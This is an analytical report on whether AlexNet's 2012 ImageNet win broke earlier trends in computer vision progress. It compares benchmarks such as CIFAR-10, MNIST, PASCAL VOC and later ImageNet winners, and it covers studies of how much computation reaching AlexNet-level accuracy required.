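The case for hardware is strongest over a long period. If processor speed doubles every two years, a tenfold improvement takes about 7 years and a sixtyfold improvement about 12. Without graphics cards, a university team that had no large cluster and found no more efficient design might therefore have had to wait until around 2020 to run the same experiments on one desktop machine. This estimate is rough because processors had by then stopped gaining much speed per core and were adding cores instead.

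Hardware is a less convincing explanation for why the result came in 2012. Cireşan and colleagues were using the GTX 580 by January 2011, in time for the 2011 contest. Their program ran two to three times faster on a GTX 480 than on the older GTX 285, so the previous generation of cards would have slowed the work, but not enormously. Memory was a tighter limit. The card that Raina and colleagues used in 2009 had one gigabyte, while AlexNet filled much of the memory on two three-gigabyte cards. A team could have trained a smaller network in 2010, but probably not AlexNet.

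Training methods best match the timing of AlexNet's result because they changed a great deal between the 2011 and 2012 contests. Rectified units were in use by 2010, but dropout appeared only in July 2012, three months before the contest result. The Toronto team had also spent about a year improving its program and settings by then. The data and GPUs were necessary for the win, but they changed little between the two contests.

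The network also reached its final accuracy in stages. On the 2010 test images, the team's July version had a top-1 error 3.3 points lower than Xerox's, and the final version's was 8.2 points lower. The contest recorded only the version that was ready at the end of September, so the improvement looked more sudden than it had been in the laboratory.

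## Did other vision benchmarks jump too?

Other vision benchmarks also improved sharply once researchers applied convolutional networks to them, but at different times. The networks set records on small images, such as handwritten characters and road signs, in 2011 and early 2012, before AlexNet. The large gains in finding objects in ordinary photographs came in late 2013 and 2014 and relied on networks already trained on ImageNet.

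### Locating objects in the contest's photographs

The 2012 contest had a second task, localisation, in which a program had to name an object and draw a box around it. The program again had five guesses per photograph, each with its own box. A guess counted only if the category was right and the overlap between the program's box and the true box was more than half of the total area they covered. If both boxes were 100 pixels square, the program's box could be 33 pixels too far to one side and still pass.

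In ImageNet's 2012 results, AlexNet had a localisation error of 34.2% using the provided data and 33.5% using outside data. Oxford came second with 50.0% and Tokyo third with 53.6%. AlexNet's 15.8-point lead using the provided data was larger than its lead in classification.

But Oxford's score is a poor guide to what earlier methods could do. Amsterdam won the first localisation contest in 2011 with an error of 42.5%, according to Russakovsky and colleagues, but didn't enter this task in 2012. The winning error in 2012 was 8.3 points, or 20%, lower than Amsterdam's, compared with a 36% fall in classification.

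Part of AlexNet's lead came from naming more objects correctly. The last column below is a new calculation of how often each team drew an acceptable box when it had the right category. The calculation assumes that each team used the same guesses in both tasks.

| Year | Team | Classification error | Localisation error | Correctly named objects also located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Amsterdam | 31.0% | 42.5% | 83% |
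| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 56.5% | 59% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 34.2% | 79% |
| 2012 | Oxford | 27.0% | 50.0% | 68% |
| 2012 | Tokyo | 26.2% | 53.6% | 63% |

If AlexNet had drawn boxes only as well as Oxford, its localisation error would have been about 43%, so a little under half of its lead over Oxford came from classification. Its boxes were no better than those of Amsterdam, the 2011 winner, so its whole improvement on that entry came from classification. Localisation therefore adds little separate evidence of a jump.

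The localisation task also had no earlier trend to break, because it had been held only once before, with two teams. The comparison with 2011 is rough because some categories changed and the organisers began leaving out the 3.5% of photographs in which objects were hardest to mark. The winning error was 29.9% in 2013 and 25.3% in 2014, so the 2012 fall was about twice as large as either of the next two.

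### More categories, and a task AlexNet skipped

AlexNet's largest lead in percentage points was on the ImageNet set with 10,184 categories, where its top-5 error was 20 points lower. The gap was smaller when only the first guess counted. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that top-1 error fell from 78.1% to 67.4%, a proportional drop of 14%.

The system AlexNet beat on the larger set came from Thomas Mensink and colleagues at INRIA and Xerox, who presented it in October 2012, the month AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. They had also entered their nearest-average classifier in that contest, where AlexNet beat it by 18 points, so AlexNet's 20-point lead over the same approach on the larger set is about what one would expect.

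The 2012 contest also had a trial task of distinguishing 120 dog breeds. Tokyo won it with Fisher vectors, but the AlexNet team didn't enter, so the result can't show whether the older approach was still better at fine distinctions. The main contest suggests it wasn't, since AlexNet correctly classified 39 more Great Danes out of 100 than Tokyo did.

### Handwritten digits: a slope

MNIST is a collection of small grey pictures of handwritten digits, 10,000 of them in the test set. Neural networks had led on it for years, so a convolutional network had no older approach to overtake. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) lists the best results, all from neural networks.

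| Year | Type of network | Error | Digits wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Convolutional | 0.40% | 40 |
| 2006 | Convolutional | 0.39% | 39 |
| 2010 | Fully connected, trained on a graphics card | 0.35% | 35 |
| 2011 | Several convolutional networks, averaged | 0.27% | 27 |
| 2012 | 35 convolutional networks, averaged | 0.23% | 23 |

The error fell faster after 2010, but it seems to have fallen gradually rather than in one jump. The last improvement was only four fewer misread digits, which is small enough to be partly luck. There was little room for a jump after that, because people misread about 0.2% of the digits.

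The paper reports a 41% improvement, but that is over the best result from other laboratories, 0.39%. The improvement over the group's own result from the year before was 15%. The low error came mostly from averaging the networks' outputs. Individually, the 35 networks had an average error of 0.44%, slightly worse than the single convolutional network of 2003.

### CIFAR-10: a step before AlexNet

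CIFAR-10 is a harder test that uses colour photographs of animals and vehicles, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Until 2012, its successive records came from different approaches.

| Date | System | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Local coordinate coding | 25.5% |
| 2010 | Single layer of features learned without labels | 20.4% |
| January 2011 | One convolutional network | 19.5% |
| 2011 | Sparse coding | 18.5% |
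| February 2012 | Eight convolutional networks, averaged | 11.2% |
| 2012 | One convolutional network, from the AlexNet team | 11% |

Cireşan and colleagues set their first CIFAR-10 record in January 2011, beating the previous best by less than a point, but another method retook the lead that year. A year after their first record, the same group cut the record error by 7.3 points, or 39%. That was slightly larger than the proportional fall in ImageNet's winning error eight months later.

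The formula used for the ImageNet contest gives a similar result here. If the best errors of 2010, 2011 and 2012 were 20.4%, 18.5% and 11.2%, the jump was worth 2.8 years of earlier progress on the plain scale, 4.1 on the log scale and 6.0 on the reciprocal scale. AlexNet's figures were 2.9, 4.1 and 5.7. The new calculation treats the results as exactly a year apart, which they weren't.

This estimate is also just as sensitive to the starting point. The first two results in the table date from 2010, and starting from 25.5% instead of 20.4% reduces the jump to between 0 and 1.4 years. The ImageNet estimate shrank similarly when the earlier rate was based on Xerox alone.

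About half of the drop in error from 19.5% to 11.2% came from better single networks. The January 2011 program had only shifted the training pictures slightly. The 2012 program also rotated and resized them, and it used deeper networks with very small filters. The four networks that Cireşan and colleagues trained on unaltered colours had an average error of 15.9%. Averaging their predictions with those of four others, trained on pictures with adjusted contrast, cut the error to 11.2%.

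Krizhevsky and colleagues soon reached about the same error without an ensemble, which weakens the argument that the step mostly reflects an ensemble beating a single system. Their four-layer network had an error of 13%, or 11% with the local response normalisation that they also used in AlexNet. Two laboratories thus reached about 11% in the same year with different designs, and neither started from a network trained on ImageNet.

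### Road signs and Chinese characters

Convolutional networks publicly beat other methods a year before AlexNet, in a 2011 contest to classify German traffic signs into 43 types. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who helped design the winning system, gives that system's error rate as 0.56%. People had an error rate of 1.19% on the same pictures. The best entry without a neural network made about six times as many mistakes as the winner, whereas the Tokyo entry in the 2012 ImageNet contest made only 1.6 times as many as AlexNet.

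The contest was new, so these scores compare methods on one date and don't show a trend. The runner-up among neural networks was also convolutional and had an error of 1.69%. Cireşan and colleagues later reduced their error to 0.54%, or 68 signs out of 12,569.

Their results on handwritten Chinese characters are a closer parallel to ImageNet. The dataset had 3,755 categories and about 939,000 training pictures, so it was nearly as large as the ImageNet contest's training set and had more categories. All earlier systems had extracted a list of numerical features from each picture and shortened that list before classifying the picture. The convolutional network learned everything from the pixels, and its error was 6.5%, compared with 10.0% for the best earlier method.

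That is a proportional fall of 35%, almost the same as AlexNet's. On a second version of the task, which used recorded pen strokes, error fell less, from 7.6% to 5.6%. The earlier results came from a contest in 2010, so ordinary progress over two years may account for some of the difference. Sceptics could also reasonably doubt that the method would work as well on photographs, which are much more complex than characters.

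NORB, a set of photographs of toys, is weaker evidence of a jump. The 2012 paper reports an error of 2.7% and calls it a 46% improvement on another laboratory's 5.0%. But the same group had already reported 2.5% in January 2011, using a hand-designed contrast filter. If both results used the same version of the dataset, the lowest error on NORB didn't improve in 2012.

### Finding objects in PASCAL VOC

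Researchers at the contest's 2012 workshop argued about how much AlexNet's win meant. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) sums up the dispute as whether the result would carry over to detection on PASCAL VOC, the older competition with 20 categories. In detection, a program must find every object in a photograph that belongs to one of the categories and draw a box around each one.

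The usual score is mean average precision, where higher is better. A detector lists its boxes in order of confidence. Suppose the test photographs contain two cows, and the first and third boxes on the list are right. Precision is the fraction of boxes so far that are correct, so it is 1 at the first cow and two out of three, or 0.67, at the second. The average precision for cows is the mean of these two values, about 0.83, although benchmarks differ slightly in how they average. The final score is the mean over all 20 categories.

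Progress on this task was slow from 2010 to 2012. Girshick and colleagues write that the small gains came from combining systems or slightly changing successful methods. Their own system, R-CNN, made larger gains in two stages. The table gives scores on the VOC 2010 test photographs.

| System | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Deformable part model, based on hand-designed descriptions of edges | 33.4% |
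| Amsterdam's system, based on SIFT and colour | 35.1% |
| Regionlets, based on several hand-designed features | 39.7% |
| SegDPM, a part model combined with a system that outlines objects | 40.4% |
| R-CNN, first version, November 2013 | 43.5% |
| R-CNN, revised version, 2014 | 53.7% |

The November 2013 version was only 3.1 points ahead of SegDPM, the best earlier system. The revision, which scored the usually quoted 53.7%, was 13.3 points ahead. That is a large gain within a year for a benchmark that had barely been moving, but it came in two steps and was less sudden than it looks from the 53.7% alone.

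### How R-CNN reused an ImageNet network

PASCAL VOC had too few labelled photographs to train a network of AlexNet's size, so Girshick and colleagues pretrained a network with AlexNet's design on the 1.2 million photographs of the 2012 ImageNet contest, using only the category labels. Then they replaced its 1,000-output last layer with one that had 21 outputs, for PASCAL's 20 categories and "background". They continued training on PASCAL photographs at a tenth of the original learning rate, so that the network would adapt without losing what it had learned.

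To find objects in a new photograph, the program goes through these steps:

1. An existing method called selective search proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object.
2. The program stretches or squeezes each region into a square of 227 pixels and feeds it to the network.
3. It takes 4,096 numbers from the layer before the last as a description of the region.
4. A linear support vector machine for each category scores the description.
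5. The program drops boxes that overlap a higher-scoring box of the same category, and a final formula adjusts the position of those that remain.

Apart from its network, R-CNN is much like the older approach, with a list of numbers for each region followed by linear classifiers. Amsterdam's system is the best comparison because it used the same proposed regions. Before the final adjustment of the boxes, R-CNN scored 50.2%, 15.1 points above Amsterdam's 35.1%, even though its lists were about ninety times shorter.

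Tests on the VOC 2007 photographs show how much of the gain came directly from ImageNet. Girshick and colleagues first left the ImageNet-trained network unchanged and trained only the linear classifiers on PASCAL. The best layer scored 46.2%, already 12.5 points above the deformable part model. Training the network further on PASCAL raised the score to 54.2%, and adjusting the boxes raised it to 58.5%.

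The network alone was not enough to beat the older part model. A different research group trained one to predict box positions directly and scored 30.5% on the same photographs, below the part model's score. R-CNN's result also depended on small choices in training, such as how much of an object a region could cover and still be labelled background. A bad cut-off lowered the score by four or five points.

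### Hand-designed features still won ImageNet's detection task in 2013

ImageNet added its own detection task in 2013, with 200 categories, and the winner still relied mainly on hand-designed features. The University of Amsterdam and its spin-off company Euvision used selective search and colour SIFT descriptors with a new way of encoding them. Their winning run, which scored a mean average precision of 22.6% in that year's ImageNet results, also used a convolutional network to estimate which objects a photograph was likely to contain. A run without that network scored 19.2%, so most of the performance came from the older method.

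Teams that relied on convolutional networks had very mixed results:

| Team | How the network learned | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| OverFeat, from New York University | Pretrained on the classification photographs | 19.4% |
| University of Toronto | Detection photographs only | 11.5% |
| University of Illinois | Pretrained on the classification photographs, with no proposed regions | 1.0% |

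The Toronto researchers were not the three who built AlexNet, but they were from the same university and knew how to train such networks. Without pretraining, their network scored about half as much as the winner and barely more than Sun Yat-sen University's deformable part model, which scored 10.5%. The Illinois team deliberately kept its system simple. It used a pretrained network like AlexNet but never trained it on background regions, and the system almost completely failed. Success at detection needed both a network trained on many photographs and a good way of choosing which parts of an image to examine.

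R-CNN combined the two. In the revised paper, Girshick and colleagues report a score of 31.4% on the 2013 contest's test photographs, 8.8 points above that year's winner, from Amsterdam. Unlike the Amsterdam team, they had also trained their network on the classification photographs.

### Transfer to small collections of photographs

Caltech-101 and Caltech-256 are older sets of photographs with about 100 and 256 categories. Researchers commonly trained on only 15 to 30 pictures per category of Caltech-101. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus took a network trained on ImageNet, retrained only its final softmax classifier on each Caltech set, and beat the best earlier results on both.

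Training such a network on the Caltech pictures alone would have given it far less label information to learn from. With 30 pictures in each of 101 categories, there are 3,030 labels, each carrying less than seven bits, or about 20,000 bits in total. By the same count, the ImageNet contest supplied 12 million bits. Nearly everything the network could recognise in a Caltech photograph must therefore have come from ImageNet.

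Other researchers could soon do the same without training a large network themselves. In 2013, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published DeCAF, a free program that reproduced AlexNet, and promised to release the trained weights too. The group's entry in that year's classification contest, a single network, had a top-5 error of 19.2%. The team attributed the gap of about one point from the original to leaving out the random colour shifts. It wrote in its summary for ImageNet that it had entered mainly to promote the software, and that it had promising early results in transferring the features to other tasks. Two of DeCAF's researchers, Jeff Donahue and Trevor Darrell, also worked on R-CNN, which came from the same university.

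### One jump or several?

The gains on PASCAL VOC and Caltech mostly carried over from the ImageNet jump. Neither benchmark had enough labelled photographs of its own to train a network like AlexNet, and Toronto's detection result suggests that even a larger set was not enough. Treating each gain as a new break in trend would count the same advance several times.

A later experiment showed more plainly that better ImageNet classifiers were producing better PASCAL detectors. Girshick and colleagues replaced the AlexNet design in R-CNN with a 16-layer network that had done well in the 2014 ImageNet contest. They changed almost nothing else, and the score on PASCAL VOC 2007 rose from 58.5% to 66.0%.

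The transfer results are still strong evidence that AlexNet had learned something general about photographs, and not just quirks of how ImageNet's organisers had collected them, such as objects usually sitting in the middle. Features that relied on those quirks would have been of little use on PASCAL, where objects are often small, partly hidden or off to one side. Yet AlexNet's features beat ones that researchers had refined on PASCAL for years.

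The small-picture results are much more independent. Those networks started from random weights, trained only on each benchmark's own pictures, and set their records before October 2012. Their ideas were still connected to AlexNet's, since the AlexNet paper cites Cireşan and colleagues and compares its layout across two graphics cards with theirs. But the results show that convolutional networks trained on graphics cards could cut error by a third or more on several unrelated tasks, so AlexNet's result is unlikely to have been peculiar to one contest.

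Results on other vision benchmarks are weaker evidence of breaks in trends. Only MNIST and CIFAR-10 have several earlier results to compare with, and only CIFAR-10 has a clear step. The table lists the benchmarks roughly by date. Changes are from the best earlier result, and any percentage in brackets is the proportional fall in error.

| Benchmark | Earlier trend | Early convolutional result | Date | Size of the change | Network trained on ImageNet? |
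|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Neural networks already led | 0.40% error (not the first) | 2003 | Gradual fall to 0.23% by 2012 | No |
| CIFAR-10 | 25.5% to 20.4% error in 2010 | 19.5% error | January 2011 | 0.9 points, then 7.3 points (39%) in February 2012 | No |
| German traffic signs | None, new in 2011 | 0.56% error | 2011 | About one-sixth of the best non-neural error | No |
| Chinese characters, scanned | 10.0% error in 2010 | 6.5% error | February 2012 | 3.5 points (35%) | No |
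| ImageNet localisation | One contest, 42.5% error | 34.2% error | October 2012 | 8.3 points (20%) | Yes |
| ImageNet, 10,184 categories | Best published top-5 error 60.9% | 40.9% top-5 error | 2012 | 20.0 points (33%) | Yes |
| ImageNet detection | None, new in 2013 | 19.4% precision (OverFeat) | 2013 | 3.2 points below the winner | Yes |
| PASCAL VOC 2010 detection | Slow, best 40.4% precision | 43.5% precision | November 2013 | 3.1 points, then 13.3 in the 2014 revision | Yes |
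| Caltech-101 and Caltech-256 | Led by other methods | New best on both | November 2013 | Clear improvement on both | Yes |

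## How quickly did rivals close the gap, and did error keep falling as fast?

Rivals closed the gap in about a year. Nine teams at the 2013 contest beat AlexNet's provided-data error of 16.4%, and the winner, Clarifai, had an error of 11.7%. The winning error then fell by 43% in 2014 and 46% in 2015, both proportionally larger than the 36% fall in 2012.

### Who beat AlexNet in 2013?

AlexNet's win drew many more people into the contest. Russakovsky and colleagues count 24 teams across all tasks in 2013, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined. Of these, 18 entered classification, up from six in 2012, and 16 of the 18 used convolutional networks. The table shows the best result each of those 16 teams achieved using only the provided data, taken from ImageNet's 2013 results.

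| Team | Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifai | Several networks | 11.7% |
| National University of Singapore (NUS) | Networks plus an older-style system | 13.0% |
| Zeiler and Fergus, New York University | Five networks | 13.5% |
| Andrew Howard | Several networks | 13.6% |
| OverFeat, New York University | Seven networks | 14.2% |
| University of Amsterdam and Euvision | Several networks | 14.3% |
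| Adobe and University of Illinois | Six networks | 15.2% |
| Oxford | One network plus the Deep Fisher Network | 15.2% |
| CognitiveVision (Microsoft Research and Harbin Institute of Technology) | Network with a two-stage training scheme | 16.1% |
| *AlexNet, 2012* | *Five networks* | *16.4%* |
| University of California, Berkeley | One network | 19.2% |
| IBM and University of Illinois | Three networks | 20.7% |
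| Saint Petersburg State University | Several networks | 20.9% |
| Minerva (Microsoft Research and Chinese universities) | One very large network | 21.7% |
| Orange Labs Beijing | One network | 25.2% |
| Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications | One network | 25.2% |
| Third Research Institute of China's Ministry of Public Security | One network | 26.2% |

Another Clarifai entry, which added one network trained on 5,000 categories, had an error of 11.2%. Like AlexNet's 15.3%, that figure comes from an entry that used outside data, though people sometimes quote it as the 2013 result.

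No later team had as large a lead as AlexNet's. Clarifai finished 1.2 points ahead of NUS, compared with AlexNet's 9.8-point lead over Tokyo. The next three teams were so close that their 99.9% confidence intervals overlapped.

The nine teams weren't fully independent. Matthew Zeiler was the only person listed for Clarifai, and he and Rob Fergus made up the team that came third. Fergus also worked on OverFeat, so three of the top five entries came from a small group of people connected to New York University. Oxford passed AlexNet only by adding its Deep Fisher Network. NUS didn't need its older-style system to pass AlexNet, because six of its networks together had an error of 15.0%.

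Comparing single networks removes the effect of averaging. A single AlexNet had an error of 18.2% on the 2012 validation images. Clarifai's best single network had an error of 12.5% on the test images, which is 31% lower, and OverFeat's had 15.7%. Most of Clarifai's improvement therefore came from a better network rather than a larger ensemble.

### How hard was AlexNet to copy?

Most groups could get a network of this kind working within a year, but seven of the sixteen couldn't match AlexNet's error. Berkeley's single-network copy, DeCAF, came within about a point of the original. The other six did clearly worse, and three of them finished behind Tokyo's Fisher vector entry (24.4% error).

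Computing power explains only some of this spread, as the teams' own summaries show.

| Team | Reported training | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifai, single network | 65 million weights, ten days on one GPU | 12.5% |
| IBM, networks only | Ten days on one GPU | 20.8% |
| Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications | One week on one GPU | 25.2% |
| Third Research Institute | 35 million weights, two days on one GPU | 26.2% |

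The Third Research Institute chose a small, fast network, and IBM's ten days may have been the total for its three networks. But the Beijing team trained a network with AlexNet's basic layout for a week and still finished seven points behind the original.

Several teams changed parts of the design without lowering the error, and some changes raised it. Minerva replaced the rectified linear unit with newer functions and built networks with up to about 120 million weights, twice as many as AlexNet. None of its entries had an error below 21.7%, and one with extra connections that skipped layers had an error of 26.7%. The Saint Petersburg team's ordinary network had an error of 21.6%. Rotating and resizing the training pictures, which had worked for Cireşan and colleagues on small images, gave an error of 26.4%. Replacing the softmax layer with a support vector machine gave 99.5%, the same as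 random guessing.

Experience didn't guarantee a good result. Kuiyuan Yang and Yalong Bai belonged to both the Minerva and CognitiveVision teams, whose best errors were 21.7% and 16.1%. A network like AlexNet has many settings that interact, such as the learning rate and how the program crops the pictures. Krizhevsky had spent about a year adjusting them.

### What made copying possible?

Krizhevsky's code helped several teams get started. The Third Research Institute built its network on his program cuda-convnet, and NUS thanked him for sharing the core code. The 2012 paper also gave enough detail to work from, including the size of every layer, the learning rates and the cropping method. Adobe's team wrote that it had based its algorithm on the paper and added more filters and connections.

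Very small teams could get the hardware they needed. Clarifai, Amsterdam, and Zeiler and Fergus all trained each network on a single GPU, whereas AlexNet had needed two because each GPU had limited memory. Andrew Howard, who came fourth, entered alone through his own consulting firm.

Some of the leaders also knew the method already. OverFeat's team included Yann LeCun, who had trained convolutional networks since the 1980s, and Zeiler and Fergus had published work on learned visual features in 2011. These groups mainly lacked a recipe that worked on ImageNet, so they could move quickly once they had one.

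The Fisher vector method was harder to reproduce. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, wrote their own version because they found no public program that matched the published scores. Their version's top-5 accuracy was 17% below the 2012 contest results. Anyone entering the contest in 2013 therefore had a practical reason to choose a neural network, besides its lower error.

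### What did the 2013 leaders change?

Clarifai kept most of AlexNet's recipe, including the random 224-pixel squares, the mirror images and dropout. It had 65 million weights, close to AlexNet's 61 million. Zeiler's main addition was a "deconvolutional" technique that works backwards from a filter's output to the pixels that caused it, which shows what sort of pattern the filter responds to. He used the resulting pictures to find weaknesses in a design and choose a better one.

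Variety seems to have helped slightly in Zeiler and Fergus's joint entries. An ensemble of five networks of the same size had an error of 14.1%, while an ensemble of five networks with four different designs had 13.5%.

Howard concentrated on how the pictures were used. AlexNet kept only the central square of each photograph and discarded the edges of wide or tall ones. Howard's training squares extended into those edges, and he varied the colours more. This variety let him train larger networks without overfitting. In testing, he averaged predictions over more positions and several sizes. He also adapted already trained networks to higher-resolution pictures, which cut the training time for the higher-resolution networks by more than half.

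Other changes brought smaller gains. Adobe's program picked out nine extra squares around the parts of a photograph most likely to attract attention, which reduced its error from 16.0% to 15.2%. CognitiveVision imitated how people learn by teaching its network broad categories such as "dog" before individual breeds, but the error fell by only 0.03 points.

### The winners from 2010 to 2017

The table lists each year's winner among entries that used only the provided training data. Russakovsky and colleagues report the results up to 2014. The 2015 figure comes from *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a philosophical study of what can be concluded from benchmark scores. The last three columns were calculated for this report.

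| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in points | Proportional fall | Images per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC-UIUC | 28.2% | – | – | 3.5 |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% | 3.9 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% | 6.1 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% | 8.5 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, from Google | 6.7% | 5.1 | 43% | 15.0 |
| 2015 | ResNet, from Microsoft Research | 3.57% | 3.1 | 46% | 28.0 |
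| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 0.6 | 16% | 33.4 |
| 2017 | SENet, from Momenta and Oxford | 2.25% | 0.7 | 25% | 44.4 |

Trimps-Soushen, the 2016 winner, came from the Third Research Institute, which had finished with 26.2% three years earlier.

The categories and test images stayed the same from 2012 onwards, so changes in the test can't explain the later falls in error. The field also kept growing, with 36 teams submitting 123 entries in 2014. In ImageNet's 2014 results, 15 of the 22 teams that entered provided-data classification beat AlexNet's 16.4% error.

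### A jump, or a faster rate?

On the log scale, the 2012 result looks more like the first year of a faster trend than a one-time jump. AI Impacts looks for two fast steps in a row before it recognises a new trend, and ImageNet error had four. The table compares the actual results with two scenarios. In the first, AlexNet was a one-time jump, after which error went back to falling by 8.5% a year. In the second, error fell by a steady 39% a year from 2011, the average rate between the 2011 and 2015 results.

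| Year | Actual error | One-time jump, then the old rate | Steady faster rate from 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 16.4% | 16.4% | 15.7% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 15.0% | 9.6% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 13.7% | 5.9% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 12.6% | 3.6% |

The second story fits much better. It matches the 2015 result by construction, but it also comes within about two points of the results in between, and AlexNet's error was slightly higher than it predicts. If the old rate had continued from 2011, error would have been far higher in 2015. Measured in logarithms, only about 22% of the improvement beyond the old rate came in 2012, and the rest came over the next three years.

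The lead over the old trend therefore kept growing. On the log scale, AlexNet was 4.1 years ahead of the trend, Clarifai 6.9, GoogLeNet 12.2 and ResNet 18.2. The field passed AI Impacts' ten-year mark in 2014, but in several steps rather than one.

This conclusion depends partly on the scale. In percentage points, the 2012 fall was the largest, almost twice as large as any later one. But the error rate was then only 16.4%, so falls of that size couldn't continue for long. The number of images per mistake, which is the reciprocal of the error rate, rose more in every later year than in 2012.

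The old rate is still the weakest part of the comparison. The change to 39% a year is much smaller when measured against the 23% fall in Xerox's own error in 2011. More teams also entered after 2012, and a larger field tends to produce a better winner even if the typical entry stays the same. This effect would be hard to separate from AlexNet's, since AlexNet's success was a large part of why more teams entered.

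Yearly contest results also can't be used to distinguish a sudden jump from a fast but smooth improvement within the year, because both appear as one large step. AlexNet's lead over the other 2012 entries is better evidence of a jump than the series of yearly winning error rates.

### What kept error falling?

Deeper networks were the most visible change. AlexNet had eight layers with weights. In 2014 Oxford's team tested networks with up to 19 and came second with an error of 7.3%. Its single 16-layer network had an error of 8.4%, well below that of Clarifai's whole ensemble the year before. GoogLeNet, also from 2014, had 22 layers, and the 2015 ResNet had 152.

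More layers normally mean more arithmetic. GoogLeNet limits this by combining the outputs of many filters into a smaller number before applying larger filters, which need more computation. For example, a layer with 256 inputs and 256 filters of three by three pixels needs 256 × 256 × 9 = 589,824 weights. If one-by-one filters first reduce the 256 inputs to 64, the two steps together need 16,384 + 147,456 = 163,840 weights, less than a third as many. These savings allowed the network to be both deeper and wider.

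Very deep networks were also hard to train. Backpropagation multiplies slopes from layer to layer, so if each of ten layers has a slope of 0.5, only about a thousandth of the signal reaches the first one. ResNet's designers dealt with this by adding shortcuts called residual connections. Instead of replacing its input $x$ with a new output $F(x)$, a group of layers adds to it:

$$y = x + F(x)$$

The slope is now 1 plus the slope of $F$, so the signal has a direct path back through the network. If a group of layers isn't useful, training can push $F(x)$ towards 0, which leaves the input unchanged. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) cites an error of 4.49% for a single 152-layer ResNet on the validation images. Averaging several networks lowered the contest entry's error to 3.57%.

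Batch normalisation, which came out between the 2014 and 2015 contests, made training much faster. It rescales the outputs within a network so that they have a similar average and spread over each batch of photographs. Hernandez and Brown cite a 14-fold reduction in the computation needed to match the accuracy of Inception, a network in the GoogLeNet family.

### How much less computation did AlexNet's accuracy need?

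Hernandez and Brown measured progress by the computation needed to reach a fixed accuracy, a measure the contest didn't use. They retrained AlexNet, got a top-5 error of 20.9% with a single network, and counted the arithmetic that about 15 later designs needed to do as well. By 2019 the requirement had fallen by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Improvements in computer chips at the traditional rate of Moore's law would have given a factor of 11 over the same period.

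The gain has two parts, fewer passes through the photographs and less arithmetic per pass.

| Design | Fewer passes | Less arithmetic per pass | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11 times | 0.38 times (more arithmetic) | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet | 8.2 times | 1.35 times | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet, second version | 4.5 times | 5.5 times | 25 times |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 times | 2.0 times | 44 times |

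GoogLeNet required more computation per image than AlexNet, but its accuracy improved far more with each pass through the training data. EfficientNet-b0 reached AlexNet's accuracy after about four passes, compared with 90 for AlexNet.

A better contest score didn't always mean greater efficiency. One of Oxford's 2014 designs ended with a lower error than AlexNet by using more computing power, and Hernandez and Brown found that it took more computation than AlexNet to reach each level of accuracy along the way.

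The factor of 44 depends on details of the measurement. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its creators had stopped training there, the estimated gain would have been a factor of 30. Hernandez and Brown also changed the learning-rate schedules of the later networks, which often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. But they didn't tune those networks to reach AlexNet's accuracy quickly, so better settings might have produced a larger gain.

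The estimate also leaves out AlexNet's own advance. Nobody knows how much computation the Fisher vector method would have needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, or whether it could have. Hernandez and Brown think first reaching a new level of performance often involves larger efficiency gains than the improvements that follow. If so, the largest gain in this period may have come in 2012, before their measurement begins.

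### Better methods or more computing power?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated how much of the later progress came from better methods, more computation and more data. They fitted a formula to the published results of 124 ImageNet systems. In simplified form, top-1 accuracy $P$ is

$$P = \sigma(C)\,\sigma(D), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

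$$C = 0.889 + 0.159\,(\text{year} - 2012) + 0.154\,\ln(\text{computation})$$

Here $C$ stands for effective computation, and $D$ is a similar expression for data. Both are relative to AlexNet, so the year and logarithm terms are 0 for AlexNet. The formula gives $0.709 \times 0.856$, or about 61%, which is close to AlexNet's actual accuracy. Because the two factors multiply, extra computation can't fully make up for a lack of photographs.

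The formula also lets us compare better methods with more computation. One year of better methods adds 0.159 to $C$, while doubling the computation adds $0.154 \times \ln 2$, or 0.107. Better methods therefore take about eight months to raise $C$ as much as doubling the computation does. Averaging over many resampled versions of the data, Erdil and Besiroglu get nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

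They then used Shapley values, the averaging rule from game theory, to divide up the improvement between pairs of systems.

| From AlexNet to | Better methods | More computation | More data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | – |
| BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |

The first two systems date from the contest years and were trained only on the contest's own photographs, so none of their improvement came from more data. The other two came later and were trained on far larger collections. Better methods therefore seem to have mattered most in the years when the winning error was falling fastest.

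These shares can't show whether progress jumped or accelerated, because Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that methods improved at a constant pace, and they warn that they have too little data to test that assumption. Their estimate of nine months also conflicts less than it seems to with Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16, which lies well inside their interval of 4 to 25 months.

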